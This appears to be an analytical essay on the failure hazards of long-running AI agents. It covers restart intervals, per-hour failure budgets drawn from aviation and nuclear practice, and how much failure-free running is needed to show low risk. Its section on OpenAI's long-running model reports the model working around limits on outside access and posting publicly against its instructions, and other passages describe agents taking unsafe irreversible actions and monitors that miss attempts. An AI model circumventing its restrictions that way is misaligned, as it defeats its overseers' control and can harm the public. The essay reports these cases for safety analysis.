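To apply the result to what happens during a run, we must also assume that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that goes on for two more hours. METR never ran the same task at two lengths. If long tasks are harder per minute from the start, the test will point to a rising hazard even when the hazard stays constant during a run.

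*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 attempts by ten models. For one of them, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of attempts that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The paper attributes this rise to errors that make further errors more likely. But the difference appears so early that it could also mean the long tasks were harder from the start.

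So METR's data are no longer good evidence that the hazard falls as an agent keeps running. For some models, they support a rising hazard, but only under assumptions that nobody has tested.

### Hazard measured step by step

Resolving this dispute would not be enough to determine the hazard of a catastrophic failure in an always-on agent. METR measures task length by how long a human needs. An agent might spend ten minutes on a task that takes a human four hours, so converting a hazard per human-hour into a hazard per agent-hour requires measuring the agent's speed. METR also scores agents on whether they complete the task, so it would count a failure when an agent harmlessly gave up and a success when an agent wiped a customer's records on the way to the right answer.

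*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) estimated hazards directly by following agents one step at a time. In each of 84,540 runs with eight models, an agent had 20 chances to take a small reward, which ended the run, or hold out for a larger one. About 6% took the small reward at the first step, and on average fewer than 1% took it at each later step. Part of this drop is again an effect of mixing, because the runs combine different models and assigned characters. For example, the odds of giving in were more than eight times as high for an agent told to act as a child as for one told to act as an adult.

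The shape of the hazard also differed between models. It was nearly flat for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B. Waiting for a reward is a toy task, but these differences are a reason not to assume that one model's hazard has the same shape as another's.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models, most of them now old, in 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks. In the long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. These averages include runs that had already gone wrong, but a hazard is the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed, so the decline doesn't establish the rising hazard that Mittal reports. If agents rarely recover from a first error, accuracy falls like this even when the chance of a first error stays constant.

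One of Mittal's tasks, in which an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by using a tool to reveal each one, gives stronger evidence. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-step chains. If its failure rate per step were constant, it should have completed 76% of sixteen-step chains, but it completed 13%. But the results are noisy. Qwen2.5-7B did better on sixteen steps than on four, which cannot happen if a longer chain is just a shorter one with more steps added.

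### Why the hazard might rise

An agent can become less reliable at following some of its instructions as its context grows. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules and then kept a debugging session going. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, but it still included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke a rule.

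Violations depended on the amount of text rather than the number of turns, so an agent that reads a lot should reach this point sooner than one that mostly waits. Gamage did not test whether bans on dangerous actions lose their effect as quickly as bans on bullet points, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes computer-use agents that lose track of earlier safeguards and then take unsafe or irreversible actions.

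Memory that lasts between sessions can have a similar effect. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the test questions the same and varied how much harmless history an agent had stored. With most memory designs, unsafe answers became more common as the history grew. For example, an office assistant for a medical practice might use one patient's records in a reply to another. On questions chosen because they tend to cause trouble, the rate of unsafe answers reached 30% to 50% for the designs that searched most widely through old material, but stayed at around 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent items.

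In a second experiment, agents that kept their memory in ordinary files revealed planted credentials more often as routine notes built up. This happened in all seven combinations of model and platform.

It was important to keep the questions the same, because an operator who plots failures against running time can easily mistake a change in the work for a change in the agent. When the researchers ran an email agent through one Enron mailbox in date order, violations increased whether or not the agent had a memory. The emails were becoming more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

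Stored state also makes agents less accurate. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 50 to 200 sessions. Accuracy generally declined, even though the underlying model did not change during ordinary operation. Some memory systems dropped details each time they rewrote a summary. Others confused similar entries or gave outdated values.

Finally, a mistake can go unnoticed for most of a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the origins of 95 failed runs. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the original error typically came 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of all 95 runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the failure, and they nearly always ignored it.

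A simple model from the same paper shows how this produces a rising hazard. In the model, a run is sound, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a sound run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. These chances never change, but the hazard rises from zero at the first step to 1.1% after 10 steps and 2.5% after 50, then levels off at 3%. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, the hazard levels off at about 0.5%. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models safety violations in a similar way and finds points of no return in only some kinds of task.

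### A long-running model at OpenAI

Persistence can also raise the hazard, because an agent that keeps working against an obstacle has more chances to find a harmful way past it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed.

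Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent about an hour finding a way around limits on outside access. It then posted a result on a public site, although its instructions allowed it to post only to an internal channel. A test that ended after half an hour would have recorded no violation.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions in long runs, and that training the model to retain them kept it aligned for longer. The company also added monitoring of whole runs. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no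 serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The account is good evidence that evaluations can miss what a model does in long runs. These evaluations may have been too short, or they may have lacked the situations that staff put the model in, but the account doesn't show which. OpenAI says that useful evaluations should match real use in both length and situations. It didn't give the number of hours, runs or incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate the hazard before the pause or compare it with the hazard afterward.

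### Why the hazard might fall

Some failures happen mostly at the start, when an agent may have the wrong permissions, misunderstand its goal or begin in the wrong folder. Once someone fixes the problem, it no longer adds to the risk in later hours. In 13 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault arose before the work began, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task.

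An agent also picks up useful information as it works, such as which commands succeed and what its owner prefers. When Mittal shortened the history agents could see, their success rate fell faster as the number of steps grew. The text that makes an old instruction harder to find can also contain results the agent still needs.

Owners of a fleet will tend to switch off the agents that work badly. Agents that have run for a year will therefore have a lower average failure rate than new ones, even if no individual agent has improved. This is the same effect as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

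These effects can all occur in the same agent. Its hazard might be high on the first day, stay low for some weeks, and then rise as its memory fills up. Engineers call this a bathtub curve, and no single Weibull shape can describe it.

### Restarting agents

If the hazard rises during a run, regular restarts should reduce it. Suppose an operator restarts every agent after τ hours, and each restart returns the hazard to its starting value. The average failure rate is then H(τ)/τ, which for a Weibull curve with shape k is proportional to τᵏ⁻¹. Halving the interval multiplies the rate by 2¹⁻ᵏ. If k is 2, the rate halves. If k is 0.6, the rate rises by about a third, because the agents spend more of their time in the risky early hours.

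For the fleet of one million agents, assume that daily restarts give the 8.8 catastrophic failures a year of the original example. Other intervals would give these expected numbers:

| Shape | Weekly restarts | Daily restarts | Hourly restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 8.8 | 31 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 61 | 8.8 | 0.37 |

An operator who does not know the shape cannot tell whether moving from daily to hourly restarts would prevent about eight catastrophes a year or cause 22 more. The operator cannot use the shapes fitted to METR's data to find out, because they describe a different kind of failure and are based on a different measure of time.

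The calculation also assumes that a restart fully resets the agent. That is roughly true of ordinary software that slowly fills up a computer's memory, as most of the continuously running programs in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) did. It is much less true of an agent that keeps notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that its agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, and that resetting its session every hour helped. But five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, so the reset cleared the conversation but left notes that the agent could read afterwards.

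A partial reset can lose much of the benefit of a full one. Suppose the hazard starts near zero and rises steadily over a 30-day run, half because of a growing conversation and half because of growing memory files. If a restart cleared both, restarting daily instead of monthly would cut the average failure rate by 97%. If it cleared only the conversation, the rate would fall by 48%. An attacker's text or an outdated permission in the memory files would also survive the restart.

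Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the original error would have been enough to rescue only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

Restarts can cause failures too. An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat an action it has already completed, such as a payment. Maintenance can also damage memory. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained certain kinds of memory, the system lost facts it had previously kept.

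If each restart causes c failures on average, and the hazard otherwise starts at zero and rises by g every hour, the average failure rate is

c/τ + gτ/2

As τ increases, the first term falls and the second rises, so the rate is lowest when τ is the square root of 2c/g. For example, suppose there are 10 failures per billion restarts, and the hazard rises by 0.05 failures per billion agent-hours for every hour an agent runs. The best interval is 20 hours, which gives one failure per billion agent-hours, the same rate as in the million-agent example. Hourly restarts would give ten times that rate, and weekly restarts about four times.

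## Setting a failure budget per agent-hour

Whether one catastrophic failure per billion agent-hours is acceptable depends on how many catastrophes a year people will tolerate and how many hours the fleet runs. A failure budget combines the two into a requirement on each hour:

failure budget = tolerated failures per year ÷ agent-hours per year

Suppose the operator of the million-agent fleet will tolerate one catastrophe per decade, or 0.1 a year. The last column compares the resulting budget with the rate of one per billion agent-hours assumed so far.

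| Use of each agent | Agent-hours a year | Budget per 100 billion agent-hours | Necessary cut in the assumed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours a day | 8.76 billion | 1.1 | 88-fold |
| 20 hours a week | 1.04 billion | 9.6 | 10-fold |
| 20 minutes a day | 122 million | 82 | 1.2-fold |

If the assumed agents ran for 20 minutes a day, they would almost meet the failure budget. To meet it while running around the clock, they would have to fail 88 times less often. If each agent takes 100 actions an hour, no more than one action in 8.8 trillion could be catastrophic.

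If failures are independent, a fleet that exactly meets a budget of one catastrophe per decade has a 63% chance of at least one in ten years. An operator who wants a 90% chance of a decade without one has to aim for about one catastrophe every 95 years, which makes the budget 9.5 times smaller.

Engineers who run web services use a similar term, "error budget", for something different. A service that promises 99.9% availability has an error budget of 0.1%, or 8.76 hours of downtime a year. Its engineers can use those hours for risky updates and hold back new releases once the hours run out. This makes sense because the service recovers after an outage. A catastrophic failure is irreversible, so an unused failure budget is no reason to take more risk. Catastrophes are also too rare for an operator to adjust risk by counting them. Engineers whose service handles a million requests a day can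 check its errors against a daily allowance of 1,000, but an operator who tolerates one catastrophe per decade may wait years for the first data point.

### One in a billion flight hours

Civil aviation has the best-known failure budget, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for aircraft makers, traces it to the British officials who certified Concorde. They reasoned as follows:

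1. A severe accident happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of severe accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours.
3. Checking this total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which was impractical. The officials instead assumed that there were at most 100 failure conditions, meaning ways for the systems to fail catastrophically.
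4. An equal share for each condition came to one per billion flight hours.

The accident rate was an order-of-magnitude figure, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

Aircraft makers cannot satisfy the FAA just by calculating a failure rate below one in a billion. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it is. A low calculated rate is also insufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

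It also sets looser limits for less serious failures. The last column of this table applies each limit to a million agents running all year:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest rate per flight hour, for each failure condition | Failures a year in a million agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 million |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 88,000 |
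| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 876 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion | 8.8 |

The limit in the catastrophic row applies to a single failure condition. If 100 such conditions were each at the limit, the fleet would have 876 catastrophes a year. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly ten hours a day accumulates 3.65 million flight hours a year, so the same limits would allow it one catastrophe from system failures every 2.7 years. The aviation rate would therefore be far too lenient for a large fleet of agents, although aviation's method carries over better.

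### Dividing the budget among failure types

Expected numbers of failures add up, so an operator can divide a budget into shares. Aviation's 100 equal shares would leave each type of agent failure about 1.1 per 10 trillion agent-hours. Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because some failures are much cheaper to prevent than others. An approval screen can block most unwanted payments, for example, but it is harder to stop an agent from revealing something private in an ordinary email. An operator might choose shares like these:

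| Failure type | Share of the budget | Allowed failures per trillion agent-hours | Average time between failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruinous payments | 20% | 2.3 | 50 years |
| Disclosure of private information | 30% | 3.4 | 33 years |
| Permanent loss of data | 10% | 1.1 | 100 years |
| Damage to other people's systems | 10% | 1.1 | 100 years |
| Types that nobody has listed | 30% | 3.4 | 33 years |

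The shares are invented, but the last row should not be empty. OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had missed, and leaving out a reserve means assuming that this will not happen again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly recommends safety margins to cover uncertainty in estimates of both the risk and the effect of safeguards.

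### Dividing it between the agent and its safeguards

An agent can attempt a catastrophic action without causing a catastrophe if a monitor or a person stops it:

catastrophes per hour = attempts per hour × share of attempts that the safeguards miss

To stay within 1.1 catastrophes per 100 billion agent-hours, an agent that attempts one every 100,000 hours needs safeguards that miss at most one attempt in 880,000. If it attempts one every 1,000 hours, the safeguards can miss at most one in 88 million.

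Both designs meet the budget on paper, but the FAA has rules against relying so heavily on one protection. The rules apply when two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is already present must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must occur no more than about once per 100,000 flight hours.

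In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails once per 10 million hours. Its backup fails unnoticed four times per million hours, and the exposure lasts 1,000 hours. The two would fail together about 0.4 times per billion flight hours, within the limit of one per billion. The design still breaks the rules, because the backup has a 4 in 1,000 chance of having already failed.

Similar limits would suit agents. Suppose an agent attempts a catastrophic action once per 100,000 hours, and two safeguards each miss one attempt in 1,000. If their misses are independent, one catastrophe would occur per 100 billion agent-hours, just inside the budget. The FAA expects aircraft makers to check for this independence rather than assume it. Two monitors built on the same model could easily miss the same attempts.

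It is less clear how much credit to give a person who approves actions. HSE usually allows for a plant operator responding wrongly one time in ten, which would let the agent make ten times as many attempts. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. It asks whether the crew will recognise a warning and can act on it without an excessive workload, and calls for design changes if they can't. The FAA's question seems more useful than HSE's number for an approval screen that appears on a sleeping user's phone.

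An unjustified failure rate for one component can also direct effort to the wrong place. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if part C fails or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100, and C fails 1 time in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the software almost never fails will try to improve C. If they can justify only a rate of 1 in 100 for the software, the estimated rate at which it and its backup both fail is 1 in 10,000, ten times the rate for C. Ashmore argues that an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough for decisions like this one.

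### A budget that shrinks as fleets grow

If the yearly limit stays fixed, the hourly budget falls by the same factor as exposure rises. Agentic inference capacity, a measure of how much agent work the world's AI chips can support, grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. If the million-agent fleet grew that fast, the figures would change as follows:

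| Years from now | Agents running nonstop | Budget per 100 billion agent-hours | Catastrophes a year if the failure rate stays at the original budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4.6 million | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 21 million | 0.054 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 97 million | 0.012 | 9.7 |

To stay within the limit, the operator would have to halve the failure rate about every five and a half months. If the agents met today's budget but became no more reliable, the fleet would go from one catastrophe per decade to nearly ten a year.

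Capacity is only a rough guide to agent-hours. Chips can sit idle, and companies can use them to run larger models or faster agents instead of more agents. Faster agents leave the hourly budget unchanged but reduce the budget per action. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year, and at that pace the budget would shrink 18-fold in three years rather than 97-fold.

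The hardware could still support a fleet of 97 million agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips that could be built with memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of today's most capable agents at once, or about 1.9 billion cheaper ones. If 1.9 billion agents ran nonstop, limiting catastrophes to one per decade would require no more than one catastrophic failure per 170 trillion agent-hours or so. Li and Bye caution that there may not be enough demand for so many agents.

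### Fixed total or fixed rate

A fixed yearly limit does not account for the benefits of running more agents. If 100 times as many agents do 100 times as much useful work, a constant failure rate keeps the harm per unit of work the same. Aviation also uses an hourly limit, which has not changed since Concorde, so the number of failures it permits has risen with air traffic.

This is a good argument for a fixed rate when the harm falls on users who chose to run an agent and gain from its work. It is weaker when strangers bear the harm, and weaker still for a catastrophe that disrupts a whole country. A country cannot absorb 100 times as many catastrophes, even if its agents do more work. The benefits may also grow more slowly than the hours, since people tend to give agents their most valuable tasks first.

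A compromise is to let the yearly limit on failures rise more slowly than agent-hours. If the limit doubled each year while agent-hours grew 4.6 times, the failure budget per agent-hour would shrink by a factor of 2.3 each year.

### Limits for each user and for society

The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If these thresholds were applied to each agent's yearly risk of catastrophic failure, they would allow the million-agent fleet 100 catastrophes a year at the upper threshold and one a year at the lower. A fleet-wide limit of one catastrophe per decade is stricter than either, since it allows each agent a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million.

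In a small fleet, the limit for each user can be stricter than the limit for the whole fleet. A fleet of 1,000 agents could average one catastrophe per decade while exposing each owner to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. An operator should therefore set both limits and use whichever gives the lower hourly budget.

Limits set separately for each company can also add up to more risk than society would accept. If ten companies each allow themselves one catastrophe per decade, the public should expect one a year. Dividing a total among competing companies would require a regulator or an agreement between them, and a company wanting to run more agents would have a reason to ask for a larger share.

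### Starting without an accident record

The British officials began with a known accident rate, but always-on agents are too new to have one. Choosing a limit is still possible, because how much harm to tolerate is a decision rather than a measurement. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, Europe's aviation regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion rate to certain electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. These aircraft are new but share many hazards with older ones. For agents, nobody knows whether there are ten catastrophic failure types or a thousand, or what fraction of the harm comes from the model rather than from attackers or faulty tools, so any division of the budget should be provisional until incidents show which shares were wrong.

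Agreeing on what to count is harder. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). An agent that wipes out one family's savings falls far below that threshold, even though the loss would be catastrophic for the family. A budget also needs a tolerated frequency, which the definition doesn't provide. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends settling thresholds through deliberation among many groups, which seems right for a choice about who bears the harm.

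### Proposals for numerical limits

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* contrasts these with the numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power, which express risk directly as likelihood and severity. Many organisations also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines, so one company could accept an agent that another would reject.

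Supporters of numerical limits argue that the present wording is too vague to enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in creating biological weapons, which identifies the right concern but sets no threshold for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework described severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attached no probability to any specific risk.

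Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds based on expected yearly harm. For deliberate misuse, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the harm per success. For an always-on agent, the equivalent calculation multiplies the number of agent-hours a year by the failure rate per agent-hour and the harm per failure.

In their cyberattack example, keeping the added harm from a model like Claude Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. They call their inputs illustrative, and the result depends on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The exposure limit would be 7.5% at the low end of that range and 0.75% at the high end.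 They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

Their lowest proposed threshold for cyberattacks requires enhanced safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero, regardless of the harm estimate. An auditor can check this much more easily than a forecast of yearly damage, so even people who favor thresholds based on expected harm end up using a capability test as the practical trigger.

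Critics of numerical limits can also point to aviation, which does not rely on failure rates for complex software, the part of an aircraft most like an AI agent. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of such systems may be impossible and lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process for checking requirements and design that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. Ashmore acknowledges that this approach has produced a large volume of safety-critical software now in use, but objects that it gives engineers no failure rate for comparing software with other parts.

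Both points apply to agents. A calculated rate of 1.1 per 100 billion agent-hours is not enough to justify release, but even a rough budget can rule out a bad design. If an agent attempts a catastrophic action every 1,000 hours, its safeguards can miss no more than one attempt in 88 million. Relaxing the budget tenfold changes that to one in 8.8 million, still far beyond what a single monitor or a tired user could plausibly achieve.

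## How much failure-free running shows that a rate is low enough

The most direct evidence a developer can give that an agent meets a failure budget is a long period of operation without a catastrophic failure. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a period.

### The rule of three

Suppose agents run for T agent-hours without a failure. If their failure rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is exp(−rT), which shrinks as r grows. Testers can therefore rule out any rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. At the borderline, exp(−rT) = 0.05, so rT is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996, and

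95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / T

Under the rule of three, t hours of running without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/t per hour. For n separate trials without a failure, the bound is 3/n per trial. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies both figures to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Level 4 requires fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To claim that rate, engineers need 300 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 460 million for 99%.

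"95% confidence" that the failure rate is below a bound means that an agent with a rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, but the actual probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

Suppose the company behind the million-agent fleet first tests 10,000 agents for 30 days, and none fails. The test covers 7.2 million agent-hours, so the bound is about 4.2 failures per 10 million agent-hours. At that rate, the full fleet would have about 3,650 catastrophic failures a year, or ten a day.

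| True failure rate | Failures a year in the fleet | Chance of passing the 30-day test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 per 100 billion agent-hours | 0.1 | 99.99% |
| 1 per billion | 8.8 | 99.3% |
| 1 per 10 million | 876 | 49% |
| 4.2 per 10 million | 3,650 | 5% |

The test would catch an agent that fails very frequently, but it can hardly distinguish an agent that meets the limit of one catastrophe per decade from one that fails 88 times as often.

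### After one or two failures

If the testers see any failures, they can calculate the new bound from the Poisson distribution. They find m, the expected number of failures at which a count as low as theirs has a 5% chance, and divide it by the agent-hours. For one failure, exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74. For two, exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, so m = 6.30.

| Failures seen | m at 95% confidence | Failures a year in the fleet at the bound, after the 30-day test | Years the whole fleet must run to show one failure per decade |
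|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3,650 | 30 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 5,770 | 47 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 7,660 | 63 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 9,430 | 78 |

The testers have to fix the length of the test in advance. If they extend it after every failure until the result looks good enough, they give a bad agent several chances to pass.

The last column is the same for a fleet of any size. A larger fleet accumulates agent-hours faster, but its allowed failure rate per agent-hour is lower by the same factor. Showing that the fleet fails at most once per decade therefore always takes 30 years of running the whole fleet without a failure. For a million agents, that is 263 billion agent-hours. The 10,000 test agents, which are 1% of the fleet, would need 3,000 years to accumulate that many.

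Most fleets with a low enough failure rate would not pass a test that requires 30 years without a failure. A fleet that averages exactly one failure per decade has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it would have to average about one failure every 285 years.

### Aircraft software in 1993

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft computers long before anyone built AI agents. In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is about one failure per 10 billion hours. They calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure:

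| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A proper test would take even longer, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Butler and Finelli added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems. Agents are much cheaper to copy, and a million of them running nonstop would accumulate 10 billion hours in about 14 months.

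Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut called a reliability growth model. Testers remove each bug as they find it, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the line to predict future reliability. Using data on six programs from an earlier experiment, Butler and Finelli assumed that the failure rate would follow the extended line exactly. Even then, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

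Testers tend to find frequent bugs first, so each later fix takes longer and improves the program less. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites IBM's finding that about a third of the faults in its products were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a fleet of a million agents, a fault that rare would appear about 200 times a year.

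Testing faster than real time helps if a system is mostly idle, because testers can skip the waiting, but it doesn't help if the system is busy all day. An agent that takes 80 actions a day, at a pace of 100 an hour, is busy for 48 minutes, so testers can simulate its day 30 times faster. However, they will miss failures that depend on elapsed time, such as a login that expires.

### What a clean record promises

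Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in.

Suppose the assessor starts out knowing nothing and treats every failure rate as equally likely. After T failure-free hours, the chance of getting through another S hours without a failure is

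T / (T + S)

A system that has run for some time without failing therefore has an even chance of running equally long again without failing. The 30-day test covered 7.2 million agent-hours, which a million agents accumulate in 7.2 hours. After a test with no failures, the company would have an even chance of getting through the first 7.2 hours of deployment without one, and about a 1 in 1,200 chance of getting through the first year. To be 95% sure of a failure-free year, it would first need 19 failure-free years with a million agents running.

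An assessor who already has good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more optimistic, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concludes from Littlewood and Strigini that testing can make you confident that software fails less than once per million hours only if you were already that confident before you started.

### How far must a self-driving car drive?

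*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied the same kind of statistics to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

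That calculation assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate accurately, and to show that they are safer than human drivers:

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
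| Measure a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below this human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Measuring a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 failures. A count of x failures varies randomly by about √x, so the 95% margin is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. This share falls to 20% when x is about 96. If the million-agent fleet has one catastrophic failure per billion agent-hours, its operator would need about 11 years to observe 96 of them.

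For the comparison with human drivers, the required distance is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

where h is the human rate and r is the car's true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance of passing. Without it, the answer would be 5 billion miles, but the car would have only a 50% chance. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements are extremely hard to demonstrate. Showing a 5% improvement in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

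Even these figures are optimistic, since they are based on the assumption that the human rate is known and fixed. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show through test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release.

### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Ten years later, one fleet has driven almost 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same cities:

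| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

In the most severe category, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three failures, m is 7.75, so the 95% upper bound is 0.029 such crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Showing a 95% improvement like this one takes far fewer miles than the billions Kalra and Paddock calculated for a 20% improvement.

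The data provide much less evidence about deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if there had been no deaths and the software had not changed.

Less severe crashes allowed a comparison much earlier. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes, close to today's 82%. Human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over that distance, too few for a meaningful comparison.

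Outside researchers have found similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared police-reportable crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

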